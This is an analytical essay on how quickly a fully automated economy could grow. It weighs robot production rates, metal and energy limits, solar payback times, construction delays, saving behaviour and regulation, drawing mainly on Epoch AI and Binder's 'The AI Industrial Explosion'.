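Even excellent robots would take time to build in large numbers. Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. He bases this judgement on years of reporting on robots and self-driving cars, and doesn't offer a calculation.

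Epoch AI has counted how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production has been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
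| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation speculative, because growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. It considers the quadruped trend more reliable, since firms buy quadrupeds for real work such as inspection and security. The number of robotic arms has grown slowly, but they serve an established market and can do only a limited range of jobs. Their eight-year doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how quickly factories could produce robots that everyone wanted.

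To estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful, Epoch AI looks at past surges in demand. During the Second World War, yearly growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, which means doubling in about eight months. Growth in tank production rose from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold, which means doubling in under six months. In the cases Epoch AI considers most comparable, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Its other cases include synthetic rubber in wartime America, where the growth factor rose almost fivefold, and small attack drones after the invasion of Ukraine, where it rose by only about a fifth. A surge like those in the most comparable cases would give doubling times of 5–8 months for quadrupeds and 10–16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

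Wartime production could grow this fast because the rest of the economy supported it. Car factories switched to military vehicles, and the steelworks and power stations that supplied them already existed. An automated economy would have to multiply those too, so a six-month doubling time for tanks doesn't imply the same for the whole economy.

Epoch AI also looks for the parts that would run out first. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful, but high-precision reducers are not. These are gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids. The humanoids made in 2025 needed about 3% of that supply, so five more doublings of humanoid production would use it up. At the current pace, that would take two and a half years.

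Epoch AI expects production of reducers to rise at least fourfold by 2030, and thinks a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges. Manufacturers can make reducers without clean rooms and to micrometre precision, whereas chips need nanometre precision. But robots with better hands would need more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other firms built similar hands, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

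The assembly plants seem manageable by comparison. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Epoch AI estimates that it would take 40,000 people to build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

Epoch AI imagines a surge in demand at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, it considers production of 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. If production reached 5–10 million a year and then doubled every year, the total number of humanoids would pass 100 million six or seven years after the surge began, and a billion after nine or ten. Nine or ten years is close to the fast end of Lee's range, but six or seven is well below it. Lee's estimate also includes the time needed to turn a prototype into a cheap and durable product,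 whereas Epoch AI's scenario starts with robots that customers already want in huge numbers.

New products in peacetime have usually grown more slowly. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled roughly every two years. At that pace, the ten doublings from today's humanoids to 100 million would take 20 years, which matches the slow end of Lee's range, compared with five years at the humanoids' current pace. Reaching a billion would take about 27 years at the slower pace. But people who didn't buy a solar panel or an electric car could still get electricity from the grid or drive a petrol car. A robot that could do most manual work and pay for itself within weeks would attract far more investment, so a two-year doubling time is probably too long for robots that work well.

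Epoch AI's forecast assumes that human engineers and workers run the factories throughout. Robots that helped build more robots would speed up production after the first few waves, but how much would depend on which jobs they learned first. A humanoid that could only carry boxes would free some workers for the assembly line. To relieve a shortage of reducers, it would also have to help make the machines that cut their gears.

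## How much do energy, materials and building time slow growth?

An economy that could make every gearbox and chip would still need ore, power and buildings for its machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central growth rate of 0.79 a year, or a doubling time of ten and a half months, for factories that run around the clock with robots in place of staff. But this rate assumes that extracting a tonne of copper or a barrel of oil will never take more equipment than it does now, and that new equipment starts work as soon as it is made.

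Binder drops these assumptions one at a time. Poorer metal ores add about a week to the doubling time, while replacing fossil fuels adds several months. Building delays have little effect on a doubling time of a year but a large effect on one of a few weeks.

### Metals

Miners usually dig the richest ore first. When the metal content of the ore halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, so Binder assumes it needs twice as much equipment. Smelters need no extra equipment, because mines send them a concentrate of standard purity.

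Copper is the clearest example of the problem. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of wires and motors would require mining about that much again. Binder estimates that miners would then be working ore with 0.37% copper. In an economy ten times today's size, the figure would be 0.15%.

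The table gives his estimates of how much equipment mines would need per tonne of metal, compared with today.

| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths and platinum-group metals | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

These increases barely slow growth because a fast-growing economy is largely made of steel, and iron ore is plentiful. The scarcer metals need few mines compared with everything else the economy builds. Binder assumes two to three times as much equipment for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about 1.5 times as much for iron and other ores. These assumptions lower growth by about 0.02 a year and add eight days to the doubling time. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment,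 growth would only fall to 0.77 a year.

The true effect could be smaller, since firms would use less of any metal that became expensive. For example, aluminium could replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much.

However, the estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, which an economy doubling every year would reach in 3.3 years. Copper miners would then be close to a natural barrier, at ore containing about 0.1% copper. Below that level, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

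Some other metals are harder to replace than copper. Magnets made without rare earths store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Electronics firms rely on gold, and a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. The finding that metals hardly slow growth therefore seems sound for about three doublings. Whether it holds after that depends on how well engineers can manage with iron, aluminium and other abundant materials.

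### Oil and gas

Oil and gas extraction uses far more capital than metal mining, so rising equipment needs there would slow growth much more. If extraction took five times as much equipment as now, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year. If it took ten times as much, growth would fall to 0.41 a year, and the economy would take 1.7 years to double.

Large increases in extraction costs are plausible. The world has already used about half of its recoverable oil (1.57 trillion barrels, with roughly 1.5 trillion left), and the rest is harder to reach. Onshore wells in the Middle East break even at about $27 a barrel, compared with $65 for oil sands and $90 in the Arctic.

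Binder estimates that about a third of the oil extracted so far, 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. Doubling them would take another 500 billion. Transport and other uses during the expansion would bring the total to between 700 billion and a trillion barrels, which is feasible. But an economy five times today's size would need at least 2.5 trillion, far more than remains.

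Natural gas would last longer than oil, because the world has used only 16% of it. Binder expects gas shortages once the economy is eight to ten times its present size. An economy that doubled every year would therefore run short of oil within about two years and of gas within about three. Coal could support many more doublings, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

The reader who asked about gold and silver also objected that companies already turn coal and gas into oil commercially, that some of the equipment made with past oil has gone out of service, and that builders and manufacturers rely more on other fuels. Binder replied that his limit applies only to today's production methods and that plenty of substitutes exist, including hydrogen. These objections are a good reason to expect oil to last somewhat longer than he calculates. But making oil from coal would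 not reduce carbon emissions, so an economy that kept doubling would still need another source of energy.

### Solar and nuclear power

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the cost of replacing all fossil fuels with electricity. It assumes one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, since engines lose much of their fuel's energy as heat, and finds that the economy would need 42% more electricity. It then assumes a single technology supplies all of this electricity, at projected costs for 2030.

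| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, as now | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| Solar without batteries | 0.68 | 1.0 year |
| Wind without batteries | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Solar power lets the economy grow nearly as fast as fossil fuels do, as long as the power doesn't have to be stored. Adding four hours of battery storage lengthens the doubling time by half a year. The same reader objected that four hours is "not nearly enough" for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, added that batteries can be expensive, and pointed to a later part of the study that covers storage for a full night.

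The objection could matter a lot. If every further four hours of storage needed as much extra equipment as the first four, twelve hours would reduce growth to roughly 0.27 a year, a doubling time of about 2.6 years. Growth would probably slow less than that, because an economy could run some of its most power-hungry plants only by day or use nuclear power at night. But nuclear stations take a long time to build, and the table leaves out building time.

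Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a different kind of battery, which stores energy by turning iron ore into iron and releases it by letting the iron rust. Iron ore costs almost nothing, so these batteries take much less energy to make than lithium-ion ones of the same capacity. They return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion. The catalyst in his design would have to last a year, but engineers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Cheap overnight storage therefore looks possible, but an automated economy couldn't simply copy it from today's factories.

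### Energy payback

Solar panels also take energy to make. A panel's energy payback time, t, is how long it takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

Suppose that 100 panels have a payback time of one year. If the economy uses their electricity for nothing except making panels, they can provide the energy for 100 more in a year. The initial growth rate is 1 a year, and it can't be higher however cheap everything else becomes. In general,

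g ≤ 1 / t

The shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, or about eight months for a payback time of one year. It is shorter than the payback time because new panels help power the production of the next ones.

According to the *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, solar systems now take about one year, depending on location, to generate as much energy as it took to make them. Multiplying this time by the economy's continuous growth rate gives the share of the systems' electricity needed to make more of them. An economy that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.69 per year, so it would use 69% of the electricity from its panels to make new ones. Doubling every week means a growth rate of 36 per year, which would take 36 times as much electricity as the panels produce.

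A solar panel's energy payback time depends considerably on where it is installed. An earlier edition, reported in pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), compared the same Chinese-made panel on roofs around the world and found payback times from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada. To double every year, an economy would have to use 30% of its solar electricity to make new panels at India's payback time, and 98% at Canada's.

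These figures are too favourable for an economy that runs entirely on solar power. pv Europe's *Fraunhofer ISE PV Report* explains that the usual definition converts a panel's electricity into the fuel a power station would have burned to generate it. This counts more energy than the panel delivers. The conversion makes sense while panels replace coal and gas, but in an all-solar economy only the electricity itself can be used to make new panels.

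For an all-electric economy with present-day solar farms, *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a payback time of about 1.6 years. By the same measure, steelworks take about 19 days to make the steel needed to reproduce themselves, and machine-tool makers about 29 days to make the tools. Power is by far the slowest part of this economy to reproduce. It limits growth to 0.64 a year, so the economy couldn't double in less than 13 months. With the demands of other industries included, growth is 0.48 and the doubling time is 1.4 years. (The first part of the study gives a faster rate, 0.61, for solar power without batteries at 2023 costs. The two calculations may price the panels differently.)

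This weakens Binder's estimate that existing or older production methods could double the economy every four to eight months. Those methods use fossil fuels. With today's solar farms, even an economy that had no offices and ran its factories day and night would take more than a year to double. Doubling in four to eight months without fossil fuels would require redesigning the solar panels as well as the factories.

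Binder's own redesign suggests that payback times could be much shorter. A weekly doubling requires a payback time of about ten days, and his short-lived solar power system comes close, at 10.4 days, mainly because it uses less material. His panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre and looks more like the plastic sheeting that farmers spread over soil than a normal solar panel. Better ways of making the materials would help less, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy the chemistry requires.

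Nearly two-thirds of the energy needed to make this system goes into cables, converters and power lines rather than panels or batteries. If making the system were the only energy requirement, doubling would take about a week. Including the energy to build the smelters and factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and delays raise it to 16. If the factories were as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days, not counting delays.

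Very small machines wouldn't necessarily double faster, because storing electricity overnight would still require batteries and sending it across a country would still require power lines. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if machines could use all their power where they collected it, but that would be difficult in an economy with separate mines, smelters and factories.

### Building time

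A half-finished factory takes up materials and machinery without producing anything. A two-year wait matters little when the economy is growing at 3% a year, because the economy is only about 6% larger by the time the factory opens. If the economy doubles every year, it is four times as large by then.

To calculate the effect, suppose that a set of equipment makes A times its own value in new equipment each year, and that new equipment takes L years to start work. The equipment starting work today is what the economy made L years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of exp(gL). The growth rate is therefore

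g = A × exp(−gL)

With no delay, g equals A, so an A of 0.79 gives a doubling time of 0.88 years. With a six-month delay, g falls to 0.59 and the doubling time rises to about 1.2 years. This simple formula comes close to the full input-output calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which gives a g of 0.58 for a six-month delay to both buildings and equipment.

The delay in the formula is shorter than the time a factory takes to build. Builders pour the foundations at the start but install the last machines just before opening, so the average item sits unused for about half the construction period. A factory that takes six months to build therefore causes a delay of about three months.

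Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as the best current practice. Suppliers can deliver standard machinery within weeks, but some specialised equipment takes more than a year. Binder expects robot crews working day and night to finish a factory in three to six months.

Yearly doubling doesn't depend on such fast building. If factories took one or two years to build, as is typical today, and the average wait for equipment were three months, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.57 to 0.63 a year and double in 1.1 to 1.2 years. Even if buildings had an average delay of two years, which means four years of construction, and equipment had a delay of six months, the economy would double in a year and a half.

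Delays slow growth more when the economy also switches away from fossil fuels. Binder's final range of nine months to 1.2 years assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. At the slower end, he doubles the equipment needed for mining and fuel extraction to account for both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels, which gives a growth rate of 0.70 before delays. But his own rates are 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar power with four hours of batteries. With the same delays, the formula gives doubling times of about 1.6 and 1.7 years for these rates. The slower end of the range should therefore be closer to 1.75 years, unless solar power and storage improve beyond the 2030 projections or the economy keeps burning fossil fuels.

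For much faster growth, building time becomes the main obstacle. The next table shows how productive equipment would have to be to reach each doubling time, measured by A, the number of times a set of equipment makes its own value in a year. Binder's central figure for A with present-day technology is 0.79.

| Doubling time | No delay | Three-month delay | Six-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
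| One year | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Six months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| One month | 8 | 67 | 530 | 34,000 |
| Two weeks | 18 | 1,650 | 150,000 | 1.3 billion |

A factory built as fast as Tesla's would cause a delay of roughly three months. For the economy to double every two weeks despite that delay, equipment would have to make its own value 1,650 times a year, or about once every five hours. That is about 2,000 times as productive as equipment is now. Equipment would have to be this productive because the economy would grow about 90-fold during the three months, so far more equipment would be waiting to start work than already running.

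Better machines only partly make up for slow building. With a three-month delay, raising A from 10 to 100 shortens the doubling time only from about 66 days to 27. If the delay were cut to ten days, an A of about 30 would be enough for the economy to double in two weeks.

Binder's 16-day estimate for solar power depends on very fast construction. Claude estimated for him that most of the plants would take two to three weeks to build, and that aluminium smelters and porcelain kilns would take up to five weeks, partly because their linings crack if heated too quickly. If these plants took 168 days instead, the average wait would be 84 days, and an economy doubling every 16 days would grow about 38-fold in that time.

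Nobody has built a complete smelter in five weeks. The plants in the design only have to last a year, so they could be much lighter than today's, and prefabricated parts would help. But a doubling time of weeks requires new construction methods as well as better solar panels.

### Can the economy grow faster than its mines?

Mines generally take longer to build than factories. A critic of Forethought's estimate cited global averages of 1.8 years to plan and permit a mine and 2.6 years to build it, after more than a decade of exploration. The critic concluded that mining couldn't keep up if the number of robots doubled every year.

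Davidson, the estimate's co-author, replied that the economy could double in less than three years even if a mine takes three years to build. Firms could start eight times as many mines in advance, much as Binder suggested for chip factories. This would take a larger share of the robots' work at the start, but Davidson thinks the economy could manage it because mines cost much less than manufacturing equipment.

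The formula supports him. Even if all equipment in the economy took three years to start work, an A of 0.79 would give a growth rate of 0.31 and a doubling time of 2.2 years. But most equipment would be ready much sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts mining at roughly 4% of the supply chain for investment. If mines make up 4% of all capital and only they have a three-year delay, the doubling time rises from ten and a half months to 13. If the spending is spread over the construction period, so that the average delay is a year and a half, the doubling time is a little over 11 months.

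His argument covers construction but not exploration. An economy that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years, and no firm could sensibly search for ore on that scale in advance. The first few doublings would have to rely on deposits that geologists have already found. Known iron reserves, at least, are large enough for this, since they would last 76 years at today's rate of mining.

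Starting more mines at once also stops working as growth speeds up. With a six-month doubling time, the economy would grow 64-fold in the three years it takes to open a mine. If mines would normally be 4% of its capital, paying for them three years ahead would take more than twice as much capital as everything else. With a two-week doubling time, the economy would double 78 times before the first new mine opened. It would need mines that could open within weeks, or would have to rely on metal already mined.

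## How much output is reinvested, and how long does the first doubling take?

Firms that start building extra mines and factories years ahead use output that people could otherwise consume. The Von Neumann growth rate leaves out this trade-off because it assumes people consume nothing.

Real economies reinvest far less than their full output. In the United States, private investment is about 18% of GDP, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and only about 13% goes into physical things such as buildings, equipment and housing. Much of that replaces what has worn out. In the earlier example of 100 machines making 80 new ones a year, owners who reinvested only a fifth of the output would add 16 machines and lose 10 to wear. The economy would take almost twelve years to double, compared with one year under full reinvestment.

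Today's saving rate is a poor guide to how much people would save after full automation. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argues that a small rise in returns would lead people to save much more. While good investments are scarce, better technology therefore mainly raises the share of income people save and has little effect on their returns. Factories that needed no workers would be excellent investments, so saving would probably rise a lot.

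### A rule for saving

Economists often estimate how much people would choose to save with a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

g = (λ − ρ) / η

Here g is the growth rate people choose and λ is the Von Neumann growth rate, which is also the return on reinvested output. ρ measures impatience. If ρ is 0.1, people value a benefit a year away about 10% less than the same benefit today. η measures how strongly people prefer smooth consumption to having little now and a lot later. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value they get from an extra dollar if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

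The rule comes from comparing a dollar spent now with a dollar invested for a year. The invested dollar grows at rate λ, but impatience reduces its value at rate ρ. People will also be richer by then, which reduces its value at rate ηg. People save until moving another dollar between the two years would gain them nothing, so λ = ρ + ηg, which can be rearranged to give the rule.

Binder's maximum growth rate for factories running around the clock is 0.59 a year once building delays and more expensive mining and energy are included. The savings rule lowers it to 0.32, lengthening the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.2. At that rate, people would reinvest a little over half of the output left after replacing worn-out equipment. Binder's results at all four levels of utilisation fit an η of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 0.1.

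Binder assumes almost the same amount of saving, with half of output reinvested, but he applies it to a maximum growth rate that doubles output in about ten months, which gives a doubling time of 20 months.

Published estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, which gives doubling times of 1.4 to 2.8 years when ρ is 0.1. Binder's study cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose most common answer was 1 and whose average was 1.35. Impatience could matter just as much, because people who fear a war or a catastrophe have less reason to save for a future they may not see. If such fears raised ρ to 0.3, the economy would take 3.6 years to double with η at 1.5.

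The same preferences would also slow the redesigned economy that Binder thinks could double every four to eight months. It would double every seven to fourteen months instead.

All of these results are long extrapolations. Economists have estimated η for people whose incomes change slowly, and nobody knows whether those values would hold if incomes doubled every two years. Binder himself says there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such an economy.

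Saving also matters more after full automation than it does now. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a lower saving rate doesn't reduce long-run growth while growth comes mainly from labour-saving technology, but it does once machines can make more machines without workers. Steigum (2011) reached a similar result in *Robotics and Growth*, using a model in which robots can easily replace workers. In that model, long-run growth can depend on people's preferences as well as on technology, and a subsidy for saving could permanently raise growth.

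Rapid growth would still leave plenty to consume. Suppose two economies start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.59 per year, and one reinvests half its output after replacement while the other reinvests a fifth. The first consumes less than the second at the start, but more after about two years and eight months.

### Who would buy the output?

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that firms ultimately make things because people want them, so as long as humans stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as people want more goods. The reader asked, "who is buying a car every other day?"

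Another reader replied that automated factories can keep building factories whether or not anyone nearby wants their products. In a fast-growing economy, most buyers would be other firms; steelworks and machine builders, for example, would sell to each other. But this doesn't explain why the firms' owners would want ever more factories. The same reader suggested that the owners might be in an arms race or want to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion, and that neither has a natural limit. The objector thought these were special cases rather than the normal continuation of today's economy.

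Ordinary wants could absorb several doublings before any such motive was needed. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. The estimate excludes new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

But poor people need money to buy these things, and full automation would take away most wages, as a third reader noted. The same reader added that an AI boom could raise interest rates and the prices of energy and raw materials while incomes from work fell. Unless governments or owners shared the gains, much of the tenfold demand would never turn into purchases.

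Binder relies more on competition. Firms compete for market share and countries for power, and when returns are high, those that reinvest most soon outgrow the rest. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead would have four times its rival's production. The rival would have a strong reason to keep building factories even if its citizens already had all the cars they wanted.

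This is a good reason to expect more saving than households alone would choose, but competition doesn't always speed up growth. Missiles and warships can't make more factories, so building them slows growth just as consumption does. An arms race would speed up growth only while governments thought they had time to build factories before weapons.

### Who would do the saving?

The savings rule treats the whole economy as if one person decided how much to save. In practice, some people save far more than others, and that difference would matter more under full automation.

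Today, returns fall and wages rise as the rich accumulate capital, because workers are scarce. This limits how far the rich can pull ahead. Trammell and Patel expect this limit to disappear once machines can replace workers completely. Most capital would then end up with people who started out rich, saved most of their income, invested for long-run growth, and found ways to make their heirs do the same.

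Charitable foundations could be among these owners. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but this would barely limit how much they could reinvest if returns were many times higher than that.

As patient owners gained a larger share of capital, the economy's average saving rate would rise. Suppose the maximum growth rate is 0.59 a year, the owners of a tenth of all capital reinvest everything, and the other owners reinvest a fifth of what is left after replacing worn-out capital.

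| Years after the start | Share of capital owned by the high savers | Growth rate per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.17 | 4.2 years |
| 4.7 | 50% | 0.35 | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 93% | 0.56 | 1.2 years |

So rapid growth doesn't require everyone to be patient, although a small group of savers would need several years to make much difference. Wars, extravagant heirs or governments could interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel discuss high taxes on capital and a minimum rate of spending as ways to limit inequality. Both would reduce saving, and therefore growth.

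### Starting from today's economy

Even owners who wanted to reinvest everything couldn't do so at first, because today's economy produces many meals, haircuts and medical appointments, which can't be used to build factories. It also produces far too little machinery and metal for Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take. Binder begins with a simple model in which the existing economy stays the same size and sends a fixed fraction of GDP each year to a new, fully automated sector. The new sector also reinvests everything it makes. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy, which takes

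T = ln(1 + kλ/f) / λ

years. Here f is the fraction of GDP sent to the new sector, λ is the new sector's own growth rate, and k is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output.

Binder finds that the economy doubles in about five years if f is 13% and in about twelve if f is 0.1%. Setting λ to 0.6 and k to 3 gives similar times of 4.5 and 12.5 years.

The amount invested matters so little because the new sector grows mostly by reinvesting its own output. Halving f delays the result by at most one doubling of the new sector, or about 14 months. Going from 13% to 0.1% is about seven halvings, which adds eight years.

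Binder treats 13% of GDP as a rough upper limit, because that is all America now invests in physical capital. Even this limit is probably too high, because if the new sector took all of that investment, the old economy couldn't replace worn-out equipment and would shrink, contrary to the model's assumption. If the old economy could spare only 5% of GDP, the first doubling would take about six years.

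### Industry by industry

Binder's fuller model divides the economy into 71 industries. A planner decides how much each one produces and where to build new capacity, while people keep consuming as much as they do now. Each industry's output is limited by its existing equipment and by the supplies it needs from other industries.

The planner's best strategy is to shift quickly towards the fastest-growing mix of industries, even if the eventual aim is to make something else, such as shoes. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because the quickest route on a long drive is to join the motorway early and leave it near the end.

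Machinery and primary metals double within months because they start small. Construction takes longer. Utilities, which include electricity, are the slowest of the main industries because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses utility output to measure the whole economy because every industry needs energy.

The table shows how many years it takes to reach each level of energy output if new equipment starts work immediately.

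| Conditions | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current working hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at central cost, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at central cost, running around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Longer hours make far more difference than free labour, because existing plants can produce more before anyone builds new ones. The third doubling in the last row takes 1.1 years, close to the model's steady rate, because by then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix.

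If consumption stays at today's level while output grows, the share of output saved passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real society would wait that long to enjoy its new wealth, so he also considers versions that limit the saving rate. In these versions, consumption never falls below today's level.

The next table combines his saving limits with building delays, for an economy that runs around the clock. Each entry gives the years needed for the first doubling of energy output, then the extra years for the second.

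| Limit on saving | No delay | Half-year average delay | One-year average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% of GDP | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

With a half-year delay and half of GDP saved, doubling takes four years at first and then two, as in Binder's article. Saving more than about 70% of GDP doesn't help, because the industries that make machines can't expand faster. Without delays, energy output would double in under six years even if people saved only 20% of GDP, partly because of the longer hours.

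Demolishing or converting existing buildings and equipment would save at most a few months. Most of America's roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets supply things people need, and much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use in making steel. Converting car factories could speed up robot production, as Shulman suggests, but power stations would take just as long to build.

A real transition could be slower than the model predicts. Investors might hesitate, and robot builders would need time to learn. Market prices would also have to allocate resources, which a planner does in the model. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. People might then consume less, which the model doesn't allow.

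The first doubling might also take less time than in the model. Firms will probably have built many data centres, robots and machine tools before full automation arrives, and the model starts from an economy without them.

A more specific weakness is that the model expands utilities using today's methods, including gas and coal. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries would slow the growth of utilities, the industry that limits the first doubling, so a low-carbon transition would probably take longer than four years.

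### One model, several doubling times

Binder's work alone gives doubling times that range from four months to more than four years.

| What the figure describes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Maximum rate with redesigned production | 4–8 months |
| Maximum rate with present methods and no delays | 10.5 months |
| The same, with delays and dearer mining and energy | 1.2 years |
| The same, with a little over half of output reinvested | 2.2 years |
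| Second doubling of energy from today's economy, with half of GDP saved and a half-year delay | 2.3 years |
| First doubling of energy from today's economy, on the same assumptions | 4.3 years |

The longest figure is about thirteen times the shortest, even though one researcher produced them all using related models, so part of the published spread doesn't come from disagreement between researchers.

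Mixing up these doubling times leads to large errors over a decade. An economy that doubled every 1.2 years from the first day would grow to about 320 times its starting size in ten years. If the first doubling took 4.3 years and later ones took 2.3, it would grow about elevenfold, or about fivefold if every doubling took 4.3 years.

The choice of what to count can have a similar effect. Binder's model passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year. Reaching that number from the fewer than 100,000 humanoids made so far takes between seven and eight doublings, or roughly one every six months. Energy output doubles no more than twice in the same period. Forethought's estimate that robots take about a year to double could therefore be right, or even too slow, in an economy whose electricity supply took four years to double.

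If the first doubling takes 4.3 years, energy output grows by only about 17% a year on average, well below the 30% that many authors call explosive. During the second doubling, it grows by about 35% a year without any new technology.

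## Could regulation and politics set the pace?

The estimate of a little over four years for the first doubling assumes that firms can start building power stations as soon as they have the materials. In practice they also need permission, and voters who dislike the results may want to stop them. Most estimates leave out regulation and politics because they are meant to show how fast an automated economy could grow if governments didn't restrict it.

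Binder's figures include some of the cost of regulation but little of the delay it causes. His tables show what American firms bought in 2017, including safety equipment and legal services, but not how long they waited for permits. In the follow-up study that gives a doubling time of four to eight months, he removes all regulatory and administrative time. He also ignores waiting lists for equipment such as transformers, because their length reflects how many orders are ahead, not how long a transformer takes to make. He still accounts for a little regulation, since his limits on how flimsy equipment could become allow for the safety certification of aircraft.

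Forethought notes that people may choose not to automate all physical work, or may stop expanding industry at some point. Its estimate that robots could double in about a year does not account for such choices. Before robots are good enough to replace workers, AI could direct human workers, using phones with cameras and microphones to watch and advise them. Forethought guesses that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold, and expects its speed to depend partly on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

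Erdil and Besiroglu, who examine regulation most closely, judge it "unlikely" to block explosive growth but accept that it could cause delays. A rule that doesn't prevent explosive growth could still lengthen a doubling time from six months to two years.

### Waits, limits and bans

Waiting for permission does the most harm when the equipment already exists. A finished data centre waiting for a grid connection ties up chips and cooling equipment just as a half-built one does, so the wait has the same effect as a longer construction time.

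The table shows this effect for three economies in which new equipment already takes an average of three months to start work. The first economy has Binder's central figure for the productivity of present-day equipment. The other columns add a wait for permission, which applies to all new equipment.

| Doubling time with no extra wait | One-year wait | Two-year wait | Five-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
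| 12 months | 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 6 months | 11 months | 15 months | 2.1 years |
| 1 month | 3 months | 5 months | 10 months |

Waiting slows the fastest economy the most. Without a wait, the slowest economy takes twelve times as long to double as the fastest, but with a five-year wait it takes less than four times as long. Long waits would therefore make the disagreement about future technology matter less.

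A permit slows growth less if firms need it before they start building, because they don't have to buy the equipment while they wait. They can also apply in advance for the extra factories they will need, just as they could start extra mines early. The first projects start late, but growth can then be as fast as it would have been without permits.

If the economy doubled every year, so would the number of applications to approve new projects. An agency with a fixed staff would soon fall behind, and the delays would limit how many projects could go ahead. Officials could use AI to review applications, but public hearings and court cases would still take people's time.

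Without permit requirements, planning and building a mine would still take most of the time it takes now. By the global averages that Forethought's critic cited, permits account for at most about two-fifths of that time, and probably less, because some of the planning is engineering work that a mine would need anyway.

A limit on how much can be built has a larger effect than a delay because it ends exponential growth. In the earlier example, 100 machines made 80 new ones a year while a tenth of the stock wore out. Suppose the government allows only 80 new machines a year, however many the economy could make. The first doubling takes a year and a half, and the second takes four years. The third never finishes, because at 800 machines, the 80 new ones would only replace those that wore out.

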